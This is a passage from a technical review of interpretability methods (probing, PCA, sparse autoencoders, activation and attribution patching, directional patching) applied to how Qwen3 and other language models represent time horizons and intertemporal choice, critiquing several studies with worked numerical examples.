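As a control, Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained ten more probes at each layer on randomly shuffled labels. These scored about 50 per cent at every layer, which they take as confirmation of a genuine temporal signal. But this control cannot show whether the original probes detected time or wording. If every long-term answer ended in "development" and no short-term answer did, a probe could score 100 per cent from that word alone. Shuffling the labels would break the link between word and label, so accuracy would still fall to 50 per cent. The control does rule out a procedure that scores well on any labels, for example because test answers leaked into the training set.

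Other controls would test the role of wording:

- A classifier that sees only word counts would show how much accuracy the vocabulary can provide by itself.
- Test answers could use the typical words in the opposite sense, such as "settle the strategy before lunch" for the short term and "keep troubleshooting these machines for decades" for the long term. A probe that depends on vocabulary would get these wrong.

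High accuracy is also not unusual in these layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read an unrelated property, the reliability of a chain of reasoning, from layers 19 to 31 with about 95 per cent accuracy.

### Transfer between explicit and implicit answers

A probe that has learned something about time should also work on answers that express time differently. Both studies tested this, but in opposite directions.

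Mráz and Shenk trained on 400 explicit questions, then tested on 100 other explicit questions and 300 implicit ones. The table gives the highest accuracy across the seven layers they examined, from layer 24 to layer 48.

| Method | New explicit answers | Implicit answers |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 96.0% | 77.0% |
| Whitened difference of means | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| Logistic regression | 99.0% | 83.5% |
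| Whitened logistic regression | 99.0% | 80.3% |

Whitening improves the difference of means on both sets, as in the small example above, but makes logistic regression slightly worse on implicit answers. The best layer also differs between columns. For the difference of means, it is layer 24 on explicit answers and layer 32 on implicit ones, so a single layer may not achieve both figures.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on implicit answers and tested on explicit ones, and accuracy at layer 26 stayed above 95 per cent. That looks much better than the 77 to 83.5 per cent transfer accuracy in Qwen3-32B, but the gap could be due to which kind of answer was used for training and which for testing.

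Suppose short-term and long-term answers differ in both time words and general framing in the explicit set, but only in framing in the implicit set. A probe trained on the explicit set will rely heavily on time words, so it will lose its main cue when tested on the implicit set. A probe trained on the implicit set has to rely on framing, which also distinguishes the answers in the explicit set. Transfer would then be better from implicit to explicit than in the other direction, even if neither probe had found a general representation of time.

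The studies also differ in model size and in their choice of tokens and layers. Training in both directions on both models would show how much of the gap comes from the direction of transfer.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the probe captures time rather than vocabulary, but their early-layer results weaken this conclusion. They report that accuracy on the explicit set closely follows accuracy on the implicit set at all layers, including layer 0. If a probe transfers well at layer 0, where the network has done little with the words, the two sets probably share vocabulary or word associations that the probe can use.

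The results show that both models contain directions that separate short-term from long-term text, including text with phrases not used in training. However, these directions may reflect strategic or abstract language as well as time.

### Time horizons along a curve

Deadlines range from seconds to centuries, so dividing them into short and long loses much of the information. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also studied the activations for 4,588 investment prompts, which had either no deadline or one of 16, from one second to five centuries.

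Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which activations vary most, without using labels. In plots of the first two components, the prompts form clusters along a curve, ordered from seconds to centuries. At layer 24, at the end of the user's message, these two components account for about 74 per cent of the variance.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues caution that the plots are descriptive and that they did not formally test whether the clusters are separate. Projecting 2,560 dimensions onto two can also distort shapes.

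The clusters could partly reflect the names of the units, because the deadlines are given in seconds, hours, weeks, decades and so on. One way to check is to write the same deadline as "120 months", "10 years" and "one decade". If position on the curve represents duration, all three should land in nearly the same place.

If the curve is real, the more sharply it bends, the sooner a straight direction departs from it. For example, the horizons might lie at equal intervals along a semicircle with a radius of 10, from the shortest at the left end to the longest at the right. From the top, a step of 1 straight to the right would end only 0.05 outside the semicircle, but a step of 10 would end 4.1 outside it. For small steps, the error is about s²/(2R), where s is the size of the step and R is the radius, so doubling the step roughly quadruples the error.

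A straight direction also distorts the readings. Moving 20 degrees across the top of the semicircle changes the horizontal position by 3.5, while moving the last 20 degrees to the right end changes it by only 0.6, although the difference in horizon is the same. A probe that projects onto the horizontal direction would make the longest horizons look much more alike than those in the middle.

The direction can also change from layer to layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared directions at the end of the user's message and found that they were similar in neighboring layers but differed greatly between layers 0 to 12 and layers 18 and above. A projection that indicates a long deadline at layer 24 may therefore mean something else at layer 5.

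They also report that the direction reverses between parts of the prompt, with short deadlines at the negative end in one part and the positive end in another. This evidence is weaker because PCA does not determine the sign of a direction. If d is a principal component, so is −d. The researchers match signs across adjacent layers or positions, but signs can still differ arbitrarily between separate plots. Projecting the activations from both parts onto one shared direction would be a better test.

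### Where the choice becomes visible

Four tokens separate the user's message from the model's answer: a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, and the word "assistant". Because these tokens are the same in every prompt, any differences between prompts in the activations at these positions must have arrived through attention.

In the PCA plots for layer 31, the activations at the first of these tokens lie along a curve in order of deadline, but prompts that lead to the short-term and long-term choices overlap. Prompts without a deadline lie away from the curve. By the word "assistant", the two choices form separate groups, and the prompts without a deadline lie on the curve. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention turns the deadline into a choice over these few tokens, mainly in layers 18 to 24.

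The choice might still be readable at the first token despite the overlap in the PCA plots, because PCA plots show only the largest sources of variation. In the same paper, the first two components did not separate short-term from long-term implicit answers, but a probe could tell them apart with 99.2 per cent accuracy.

The results from early layers pose another problem. The paper reports that the choices are already clearly separated in the early layers at "assistant", and even at layer 0 at the line break that follows it. Information in a transformer never moves from later layers back to earlier ones, so layer 0 can use only the original tokens of the prompt, not anything that layers 18 to 24 computed at earlier positions.

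A separation at layer 0 must come from something in the prompt that predicts the choice, probably the deadline. In the behavioral tests, a deadline of six months or of at least ten years fully determined this model's choice, so grouping the prompts by deadline would also group many of them by choice.

To find where the choice itself appears, researchers could train a probe at each of the four tokens on prompts that have the same deadline but lead to different choices. This is hard with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Deadlines of one to five years produce both choices, but the order of the options largely determines which one the model makes. A probe could score well by detecting the order of the options rather than the choice.

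### How models represent dates and numbers

Delays and sums of money are both numbers, so research on how models represent numbers helps decide what kind of direction to look for. In *The Other Mind*, Li, Yao and colleagues asked 12 language models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. Larger models tended to treat years as more alike the further they were from the present.

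The researchers described this pattern with a distance based on a reference year R. For two years i and j on the same side of R, the distance is:

| ln|R − i| − ln|R − j| |

For years on opposite sides of R, the formula adds the two logarithms instead. If R is 2025, then 2035 and 2045 are on the same side, and the distance between them is ln 20 − ln 10, or 0.69. The distance between 2125 and 2135 is only 0.10, although those years are also ten years apart. In most models, this formula predicted the ratings of years better than the alternatives. When the prompt called the same figures numbers instead of years, an ordinary logarithmic distance usually worked best.

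Li and colleagues fixed the reference year at 2025 because estimating it from the ratings gave results they could not interpret. A separate method that did not use the formula placed it between 2010 and 2024 in the five models where a reference year was relatively clear.

They then searched the models' MLPs for neurons that responded more strongly to a figure after the word "Year" than after the word "Number". They call these neurons temporal-preferential, though the term does not refer to patience. Depending on the model, between 0.67 and 1.71 per cent of neurons qualified, mostly in the middle and later layers.

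In several models, the average activation of the 1,000 most selective neurons was lowest near the present and rose towards both past and future. The selection did not depend on how a neuron responded to particular years, so it did not create this pattern. The rise was only approximately logarithmic. In the best-fitting layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, distance from 2025 explained 75.6 per cent of the variance for past years. The neurons also responded differently to past and future years, and only future years correspond to a reward's delay.

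Linear probes on the Qwen2.5 models can first read the ordinary logarithmic distance between two years in the early layers. The distance based on 2025 becomes readable in the middle layers, and its readability peaks later. The models may therefore represent 2035 first as a number and later as a date ten years away.

A logarithmic representation of delay could itself produce hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that a network represents a delay of D days as s = ln(1 + kD) and then discounts exponentially with s:

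V = A · e^(−s) = A / (1 + kD)

The result is exactly the hyperbolic formula. The model would choose like a hyperbolic discounter, including reversing its preferences, because it compresses long delays, not because it especially prefers immediate rewards. Changing a direction that represents delay could therefore alter how long a delay seems to the model rather than how much it values waiting. The similarity ratings make this a reasonable hypothesis to test, but they don't show whether language models discount this way.

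For numbers in general, Rios-Sialer and colleagues cite *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) among work showing that models' internal representations follow scaling laws known from human perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest difference people can notice grows in proportion to the quantity, which fits a logarithmic scale. They also cite *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Attributes in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) as evidence that moving an activation along a numeric direction steadily raises or steadily lowers the number the model outputs.

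### Fitting delay and reward size

These results suggest looking for delay and reward size on logarithmic scales. Ridge regression does this by predicting a number instead of a category. For delay, it chooses the weights w and constant b that minimize:

Σ (ln Dᵢ − b − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the activation for prompt i, and Dᵢ is the delay in that prompt. The second term penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. As with logistic regression, the penalty is necessary because there are usually fewer prompts than numbers in each vector. A second regression that replaces ln Dᵢ with ln Aᵢ gives a direction for the amount.

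Without logarithms, the longest delays would dominate the fit. A one-day error would count the same for a two-day delay as for a ten-year one, although it matters far more for the two-day delay.

Delay and amount also have to vary independently in the prompts. If larger sums always came with longer waits, the regression for delay could succeed by detecting only the amount. Testing each regression on prompts where only the other quantity changes would reveal this. For example, the predicted delay should stay the same when the prompt changes from 100 dollars in a year to 500 dollars in a year.

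The reward amounts also need to vary enough. In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' sample configuration for investment prompts, each reward is either $1,000 or $100,000. A regression on only these two amounts could learn to tell four-digit numbers from six-digit ones. Adding amounts such as $1,500, $4,000 and $9,000 would show whether it also tracks value among numbers of the same length.

The directions in the two Qwen3 studies either separate short-term from long-term text or arrange deadlines in order. They do not measure how a larger reward makes up for a longer delay, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues list reward size among future extensions.

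A temporal-value direction would have to combine the two quantities. Under hyperbolic discounting, the logarithm of a reward's present value is:

ln V = ln A − ln(1 + kD)

If k is 0.01, 150 dollars in a year and 60 dollars in 86 days are both worth about 32 dollars now. Their activations should therefore have the same projection onto a direction for value, even though the offers differ in amount and delay. Researchers could estimate k from the model's choices and then train a regression to predict ln V, the log of present value, from the activations.

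A regression can predict value very accurately even if the model doesn't compute it. Suppose one linear regression predicts ln A and another predicts ln(1 + kD). Subtracting the second set of weights from the first gives a direction that predicts ln V, whether or not any part of the network combines the two. The same argument works for any other k, including one unrelated to the model's choices.

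The evidence for a combined signal would be stronger if ln V stayed easy to read just before the answer while amount and delay each became harder to read. Even then, only an intervention could show that the model uses the signal.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the methods that start from labeled contrasts can blend several properties into one direction. A sparse autoencoder offers a way to take such a blend apart. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

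h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly it is present in this activation. Training favors accurate reconstructions in which nearly all the fᵢ are zero, and it uses no labels for time, reward or any other concept. Ideally, deadlines, urgency and abstract language would end up as separate features, even where a difference of means combines them in one direction.

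Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, used this method to study another economic preference. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to divide 100 dollars between itself and an anonymous player. The two prompts differed only in whether they described the model as a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. On average, the model gave away 49.1 per cent when described as generous, 22.1 per cent when described as selfish and 46.4 per cent with no such description, so most of the difference between the two prompts came from the word "selfish".

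To find the relevant features, the researchers subtracted the selfish activation from the generous one at the last token of the prompt. They then projected this difference, δ, onto each feature direction:

score = δ · dᵢ

They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, which changed the sum of money, the wording of the task or the adjectives. They then selected the features that ranked among the 1,000 highest-scoring active features in their layer for all nine pairs of prompts and whose scores always had the same sign. Of these, they kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores, or 0.024 per cent of all features in the model's 32 layers.

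The autoencoder learned its features without labels, but selecting among them still depended on a labeled contrast between generous and selfish prompts. The score uses the same kind of difference as a difference of means, so if the prompts differ in something besides altruism, such as how the model represents a disapproving word, features for that can pass the screening too. Using features does let researchers inspect the parts of the difference and test them separately, which is an advantage.

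Zhang and colleagues divided the features by the other kinds of tasks in which they were relatively more active. They called 327 features System 1, for tasks that call for direct judgments, such as recognizing sentiment, and 328 System 2, for tasks with several reasoning steps, such as arithmetic. These names come from a theory of human thinking, but here they only describe the tasks.

The researchers then replaced feature values in the generous condition with values from the selfish one. Changing the System 2 features lowered the average gift by 10.3 percentage points. Changing the System 1 features lowered it by 1.0 points, and changing an equally large random sample of the selected features that fitted neither group lowered it by 0.6 points. A high score in the contrast was therefore a poor guide to how much a feature affected the choice.

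They also examined which output words each feature makes more likely. One feature they classify as self-interested promotes "zero" and "0", and one fairness feature promotes "split" and "50". The model answers with a number in this game, and 0 and 50 are the obvious selfish and fair answers. These features could therefore represent the answer the model is about to give rather than a reason for giving it. A feature that promotes "now" or "later" would raise the same problem in a study of time preference.

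A version for time preference could compare the words "patient" and "impatient", using many amounts and delays. Zhang and colleagues' prompts include a suitable task, in which the model divides 100 dollars between money today and an investment that returns 10 per cent after a year. They steered the model on this task with their altruism vector and plotted the resulting choices, but did not report the size of any shift.

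Features chosen for patience would also need to respond to the delay itself. The word "impatient" in a persona prompt could activate features for a personality or tone of voice that the model doesn't use when it processes an ordinary offer. Researchers could check this by leaving out the persona, changing only the delay from a week to a year, and recording which selected features change.

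## Activation patching: which components, and which direction within them, carry the choice

A probe can find a property that the model never uses, but activation patching directly tests whether the model uses it. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and measures how much the answer changes. The researcher can copy the residual stream, the output of one layer's attention or MLP, or only the part of an activation that lies along a single direction.

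### The procedure

Suppose one prompt offers 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in a week, and a second offers 100 dollars now or 150 dollars in ten years. By convention, the model's run on one prompt is called "clean" and its run on the other "corrupted", although neither prompt is faulty. Let y be the logit difference, here the score for waiting minus the score for taking the money now.

1. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores its activations. The result is y = +3, so the model waits.
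2. The corrupted prompt gives y = −2, so the model takes the money.
3. The researcher runs the corrupted prompt again but replaces one activation, such as the attention output of layer 24, with the stored clean one. Later layers compute as usual, and y comes out at +1.

The normalized effect, called recovery, is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

recovery = (y_patched − y_corrupted) / (y_clean − y_corrupted) = (1 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.6

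A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Recovery can also fall outside this range. For example, a patch that ended at −3 would score −0.2. We can't tell from recovery alone whether the choice changed. In this example, any recovery above 0.4 makes the model wait, but if the two runs had given +1 and −4, a recovery of 0.6 would end at −1, and the model would still take the money.

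This version of the experiment is denoising, which asks whether the clean activation is enough to bring back the clean answer. Noising goes the other way. It puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to ask whether the clean answer needs the original. Its score is disruption:

disruption = (y_clean − y_patched) / (y_clean − y_corrupted)

If components simply add their contributions to y, a component's recovery and disruption are equal. They differ when components interact, as the table shows for a model with two components that carry the delay.

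| How the two components combine | Recovery from restoring one | Disruption from corrupting one |
|---|---|---|
| Their equal contributions add up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The clean answer needs both | 0 | 1 |
| Either one is enough | 1 | 0 |

Noising alone would therefore miss a component that has a backup, and denoising alone would miss components that only work together.

### Lining up two prompts

Copying an activation from one prompt to another requires a matching position, which is a problem when the prompts have different numbers of tokens, as they often do when deadlines or amounts differ. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use the fixed section headings of their investment prompts as anchors, along with the option labels, amounts and times. Between two anchors, they match positions that are the same fraction of the way from one anchor to the next.

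Suppose a section runs from token 80 to token 90 in one prompt and from 80 to 95 in the other. Token 84 is four tenths of the way through, so its partner is token 86. Matching tokens by relative position keeps the patch inside the right section, but it doesn't guarantee that a number is paired with a number rather than with a neighboring word.

If the residual stream were replaced at every position after some layer, the later layers would receive only clean activations, and recovery would be 1 at every layer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore patch the residual stream only at the last token before the choice. They patch attention and MLP outputs at all positions together.

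### Screening with gradients

Activation patching needs a new run for every component tested. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from the gradient, which gives the change in y per unit change in each activation. One backward pass through the network computes it for every component. If δ is the clean activation minus the corrupted one, the estimate is:

estimated effect = ∇y · δ

The estimate assumes that y keeps changing at the same rate throughout the patch. Suppose a component's activation is a single number a, which is 0 in the corrupted run and 4 in the clean run, and the component contributes 4a − a² to y. At a = 0 the gradient is 4, so the estimated effect is 4 × 4 = 16. The actual effect is 16 − 16 = 0. The screen would put this component near the top of the list even though patching it doesn't change y.

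Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to a term that gradients leave out:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + a smaller remainder

H contains the second derivatives of y, which measure how the gradient changes. In the example, H is −2 and the missing term is −16, and adding that term gives the right answer. Most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, rather than from the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with only the component's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, which were larger than the errors without any correction.

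Zhang and Wang divide the size of the missing term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. In the example the score is 1, which means the error may be as large as the estimate. Researchers can then correct only the components with high scores. When the patch is large, they can split it into K steps and correct each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1/K². Using five steps cut the error by up to 82 per cent on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

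Integrated gradients, an older remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean activations. In the example, the gradient falls evenly from 4 to −4, so the average is 0 and the estimate is correct. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use a version that takes less compute. It moves the input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, from corrupted to clean in small steps and averages each component's gradient over those steps.

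Because this form changes all components together, it doesn't estimate the effect of patching one alone. Suppose y = a · b, where a and b both rise from 0 to 1. Restoring a alone leaves y at 0, while corrupting a alone drops y from 1 to 0. The gradient for a equals b, which averages 0.5 along the path, so a scores 0.5, halfway between its recovery of 0 and its disruption of 1. Rios-Sialer and colleagues use these scores to narrow the search, not to rank components precisely.

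They first ran the screen on the questions with one short-term and one long-term written answer. The corrupted prompt kept both answers in place but swapped their labels, so that A became B. They repeated this with both answer orders and seven kinds of label, which guards against a bias toward the letter A or the first option.

But the swap limits what the screen can find. A model that prefers the long-term answer should output A in one run and B in the other, while its preference stays the same. A component that encoded only the preference would have the same activation in both runs, so δ, and therefore the component's score, would be zero. Components that score highly must carry something the swap changes, such as which letter belongs to which answer.

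The screen selected about 0.125 per cent of all components, mostly in layers 21 to 35. Attention heads were prominent in layers 21 to 26, and MLP neurons in layers 31 to 35. Attention scores peaked at layer 24 for the short-term answers and at layer 22 for the long-term ones. No single component accounted for more than about 1 per cent of the total, and most accounted for far less than 0.1 per cent.

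A second screen used the same investment prompts as direct patching. Attention in layers 19 to 24 scored high for recovery, and the layer 31 MLP stood out for disruption. Scores for the residual stream reached the hundreds. A real patch, scored on a scale from 0 to 1, could not produce such values, so only the ranking is comparable.

### Patching the investment prompts

For direct patching, Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 71 pairs of their investment prompts. They kept pairs whose positions they could align and whose two logit differences were far enough apart to give a usable denominator. The five leading components were:

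| Component | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Layer 24 attention | disruption of about 0.56 |
| Layer 21 attention | about 0.31 |
| Layer 35 MLP | about 0.27 |
| Layer 31 MLP | about 0.24 |
| Layer 30 attention | about half that of layer 24 |

These figures don't all seem to measure the same thing. The ranking uses the average of recovery and disruption, but the 0.56 for layer 24 is disruption alone. Elsewhere the paper reports a disruption of 0.5 to 0.6 for layer 21, which is compatible with 0.31 only if 0.31 is the average.

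For layer 24, disruption exceeds recovery by 0.39, so its recovery must be about 0.17. With the earlier logit differences of +3 and −2, corrupting this component would lower y from +3 to about +0.2, nearly erasing the preference. Restoring it would raise y from −2 to only about −1.2, so the model would still take the money.

The average for layer 24 is then about 0.37, which would put layer 30 at about 0.18 and make the five averages 0.37, 0.31, 0.27, 0.24 and 0.18. The drop after the fourth component is about the same size as the drop after the first, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the first four as clearly separated from the rest.

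The paper calls the excess of disruption over recovery a redundancy gap and takes it as a sign that the model encodes the preference redundantly. But backup copies should have the opposite effect, as in the last row of the earlier table, because corrupting one copy would do little if the other took over. A positive gap fits better with components that the model needs together. The gap is largest in layers 20 to 23 of the residual stream and in layer 24 attention.

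Patching the residual stream at the last token before the choice has little effect until about layer 19. Recovery then rises steeply and approaches 1 by layer 24, so by then the activation at that one position is almost enough to determine the answer. The later MLPs, in layers 31 and 35, may help turn a decision already made into a high score for the matching letter, which would be useful for any multiple-choice question.

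The gradient estimate may have failed for layer 25 attention. The screen gave this component a strongly negative recovery score, which implies that restoring it moves the answer the wrong way. In direct patching, its recovery was 0.11 higher than its disruption, so unless the disruption was negative, the two methods give recovery opposite signs. A reliability score for this component would show whether curvature could explain the difference.

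### A deadline or a preference?

In 57 of the 71 pairs, both prompts contain a deadline. In ten, neither does, and in four, only one does. Rios-Sialer and colleagues at one point describe all their patching experiments as comparing a prompt with a deadline to one without, but by their own count only those four pairs fit that description.

The average over 71 pairs therefore mostly describes what happens when the deadline changes. A model could respond to a new deadline by checking which option pays in time, without weighing delay against money. This model often gets even that check wrong when the deadline is one to five years away.

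Separate results for the two larger groups support this concern. When both prompts had deadlines, patching MLP outputs had strong effects, and patching attention had effects across a broad range of layers. When neither prompt had a deadline, patching MLP outputs had little effect, and the attention effect peaked sharply at layers 21 and 22. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the MLPs process the deadline rather than encode the preference. If so, two of the four leading components help the model follow deadlines, and layer 24 may not be the most important layer for preferences without a deadline, though ten pairs are too few to settle this.

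Much of this comparison also relies on an indirect measure, the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, which indicates how widely the model spreads its probability. After MLP patches, entropy peaked at about 1.4 nats with deadlines and 0.30 without. An even split between two answers would give only 0.69 nats (ln 2), while 1.4 nats corresponds to about four equally likely tokens.

Some of the patched runs must therefore have given substantial probability to tokens other than the two labels. This suggests that the patch partly disrupted the answer format instead of moving the model cleanly from one option to the other. Entropy, unlike recovery, also isn't divided by the difference between the two original runs, so the lower figure without deadlines could simply mean that those pairs differed less to begin with.

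Rios-Sialer and colleagues examined one mixed pair in detail, with a deadline of eight months in the clean prompt and none in the corrupted one. Tokens 83 to 106, which state the deadline, carried the information about time. Recovery jumped from about 0.05 at layer 18 to about 0.5 at layer 19, which they take as the point where the preference first becomes available to the rest of the computation. Entropy rose to about 1.4 nats when the deadline was inserted but only to about 0.7 when it was removed, and they note that these values resemble the results with and without deadlines. Because the prompts differ in whether a deadline exists, the comparison gives direct evidence about how the model takes in a deadline but little about how it discounts money.

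### Patching without any money

In another experiment, the model only had to classify a goal as short-term or long-term. One prompt in a pair might describe cooking a warm dinner for the family, and the other becoming a top chef in the city. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the 160 of 200 pairs that the model classified correctly. Every prompt had exactly 34 tokens, so they didn't need to stretch positions.

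They patched each pair twice, once to restore "short" and once to restore "long". At the final token, patching the residual stream at layers up to 19 had no detectable effect on the logit difference. Between layers 20 and 27, recovery rose to 84 per cent for "short" and 80 per cent for "long". The main attention contributions came from layers 21, 24, 26 and 30, with a peak of 0.31 at layer 24. The largest MLP effect was 0.13, at layer 27.

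The model raised the correct answer at almost the same rate whether it was "short" or "long", but took longer to suppress the wrong answer when that was "short". Suppression passed 90 per cent at layer 32 when the correct answer was "short" and at layer 35 when it was "long". The model also made 15 clear mistakes on the original 200 pairs, each time calling a long-term goal short-term. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspected that late MLPs suppressed the wrong answer, but patching them didn't confirm this. The effect seems to build up from many small contributions.

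When all 34 positions were patched together, the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and layer 18 became the most important. These MLPs don't appear in the results for the final token, so they probably process earlier words, such as the description of the goal.

Vocabulary is a possible confound here. In 46 per cent of the pairs, the long-term goal concerns a career or mastery of a skill, and it tends to include words such as "top" and "professional". Rios-Sialer and colleagues reply that layer 24 attention is also the leading component for the investment prompts, which don't contain such words. This is a good argument that the circuit doesn't only detect ambitious language.

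It also counts against calling layer 24 a time-preference component, because classifying a goal requires no preference. The layer might represent time in both tasks, or it might help convert any decision into an answer. Rios-Sialer and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

### Does the result hold at other sizes?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues repeated the investment experiment on nine Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They expressed each layer as a fraction of the model's depth, so layer 24 of 36 is at 0.67. In every model, the effect of attention peaked at a depth of about 0.6 to 0.7. Recovery from patching the residual stream passed 50 per cent at about 0.65 to 0.70 and was nearly complete by 0.8.

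The size of the attention effect varied much more. Peak recovery was 0.86 to 0.92 in the smallest models but 0.18 to 0.30 in those with 4 billion parameters or more. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suggest that larger models spread the computation over more components, but they warn that the denominator of the recovery score, the gap between the logit differences on the clean and corrupted prompts, may be close to zero in the small models. If a model's logit difference is 0.2 on the clean prompt and 0.1 on the corrupted one, a patch that moves it 0.09 from the corrupted value toward the clean one scores 0.9, even though the model barely distinguishes the prompts.

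The similar location is therefore stronger evidence than the decline in recovery. All nine models come from one family and were tested on the same prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the location depends on the deadlines.

### How much agreement is there?

Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue that several methods converge on one set of components in layers 17 to 35. The table lists the layers each method picked out.

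| Method | Prompts | Attention layers | MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient screen | Written answers with swapped labels | 24 (short-term), 22 (long-term) | 34, 35 |
| Gradient screen | Investment | 20–24 | 31 |
| Activation patching | Investment | 24, 21 | 35, 31 |
| Activation patching, all positions | Classifying goals | 24, 26, 30, 18 | 18, 8–11, 27 |

Probing is the remaining method, with its best accuracy in the residual stream at layer 26.

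Layers 17 to 35 make up 19 of the model's 36 layers. If four methods each picked a layer at random, all four would land in that range about 8 per cent of the time. The agreement is weaker evidence than that figure suggests, because a model that answers at the end of a prompt is likely to compute its answer in the second half of its layers, whatever the question. The agreement on attention around layers 21 to 24 is much narrower and harder to dismiss as chance.

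The methods aren't fully independent, either. The gradient screen approximates patching on the same investment prompts, so agreement between the two mainly shows that the approximation worked.

Patching found a small number of components, while the gradient scores for written answers were diffuse. These results are compatible, and part of the difference comes from the size of the units. Patching compared 72 large components, the attention output and MLP output of each layer. The gradient screen scored individual heads and neurons. One MLP contains thousands of neurons, so a strong effect in a whole layer can appear as thousands of tiny scores. Patching whole layers therefore doesn't show that the mechanism inside them is simple.

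The methods do agree that attention in layers in the early twenties matters for these answers. This doesn't show that those layers are tied to time preference, because the tasks also all require choosing between two answers. A useful control would be to apply the same methods to a question unrelated to time, such as which of two cities is larger. If layer 24 attention also ranked first there, it would be better described as part of how the model answers a two-way question.

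### Patching a single direction

Even a layer that matters for time preference will carry other information, such as the amounts, the labels and the format of the answer. Copying its whole output transfers all of this. To test one direction, a researcher can copy only the activation's position along it. If v is a direction of length 1, h the current activation and h_source the activation from the other run, the patched activation is:

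h′ = h + (v · h_source − v · h) v

The activation (2, 3) projects to 3.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier toy case. A source activation of (4, 6) projects to 7.2, so the patch adds 3.6 times the direction to the original activation, giving (4.16, 5.88). The new activation also projects to 7.2, and its component perpendicular to the direction is unchanged.

This patch copies the value along v from a real run on another prompt, whereas in steering the experimenter chooses how much of v to add. If v encodes delay, copying the value from a one-week prompt into a ten-year prompt should make the model treat the ten-year delay more like a week.

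A researcher can also remove the direction:

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Removing the direction sets the projection to zero, which may not be neutral. In the toy case, the projection averaged 2.2 for short-term answers and 7.2 for long-term answers, so zero is below the short-term average. Removal would push every activation towards the short term, and the choices might change for that reason alone. Setting the projection to the midpoint, 4.7, would avoid the problem.

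### When a successful patch misleads

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching along one direction can change a model's output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

Suppose the first number is 2 for a short delay and 0 for a long one, but no later layer reads it. Later layers add five times the second number to y, but that number is 0 in both runs. The delay affects the choice only through another part of the network, which gives y = +3 for the short delay and −2 for the long one.

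Suppose we now patch along the direction (1, 1)/√2, from the short-delay run into the long-delay run. The source activation (2, 0) projects to 1.41 and the current activation (0, 0) to 0, so the patched activation is (1, 1). The second number, which was 0 in both runs, is now 1, and y rises from −2 to +3. Recovery is 1, although this component plays no part in the model's normal response to delay.

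Removing the direction gives the same false impression. In the short-delay run, removal changes (2, 0) to (1, −1), which lowers y from +3 to −2, so the direction now seems necessary as well as sufficient.

Copying the whole activation, (2, 0), into the long-delay run exposes the problem, because y stays at −2. Patching either number alone also has no effect, because no layer uses the first and the second is the same in both runs. When patching a direction has a much greater effect than patching the full activation, the effect needs another explanation.

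Makelov, Lange and Nanda report cases of this illusion in real models, including GPT-2 small on a task where it must name the person who receives an object. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad because intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet it. They also argue that the illusions found in practice result from how the original experiments trained and evaluated the directions.

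Both sides accept that a patch along one direction can succeed, and they disagree mostly about when that success is misleading. For a researcher studying time preference, splitting the direction into parts is therefore less decisive than comparing the patch along that direction with the full patch and testing it on new prompts.

The method used to find the direction also matters. In the example, the difference of means between the short-delay and long-delay runs would be (2, 0), which excludes the dormant number. A search for the direction that changes the answer most could easily include it. But a difference of means avoids this problem only if it comes from the same kind of prompt as the patch. The short-long directions in the two Qwen3 studies come from written answers. If those answers differ in urgency but plain questions about money don't, patching such a direction into a money question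 could still activate a pathway that is normally dormant there.

### A combined test on pain and pleasure

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, combined probing, steering, patching and removal to study another kind of trade-off. They asked Google's Gemma-2-9B-it to choose 1, 2 or 3 and score that many points. Some prompts said choosing 3 would cause pain, and others said choosing 2 would bring pleasure. These prompts gave the intensity as either a number from 1 to 10 or a phrase such as "extremely mild". The model chose 3 when the prompt mentioned neither feeling, almost never chose 3 when it brought pain, and often chose 2 when it brought pleasure.

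Bianco and Shiller measured the choice as the logit for 2 minus the logit for 3. At each site, they subtracted the average activation for pain from the average for pleasure to get a direction, and then ran several tests:

- They added multiples of the direction to the activations.
- They replaced the whole activation with the pain or pleasure average.
- They removed the direction by projection, using the formula given above.
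- They patched and removed individual attention heads.

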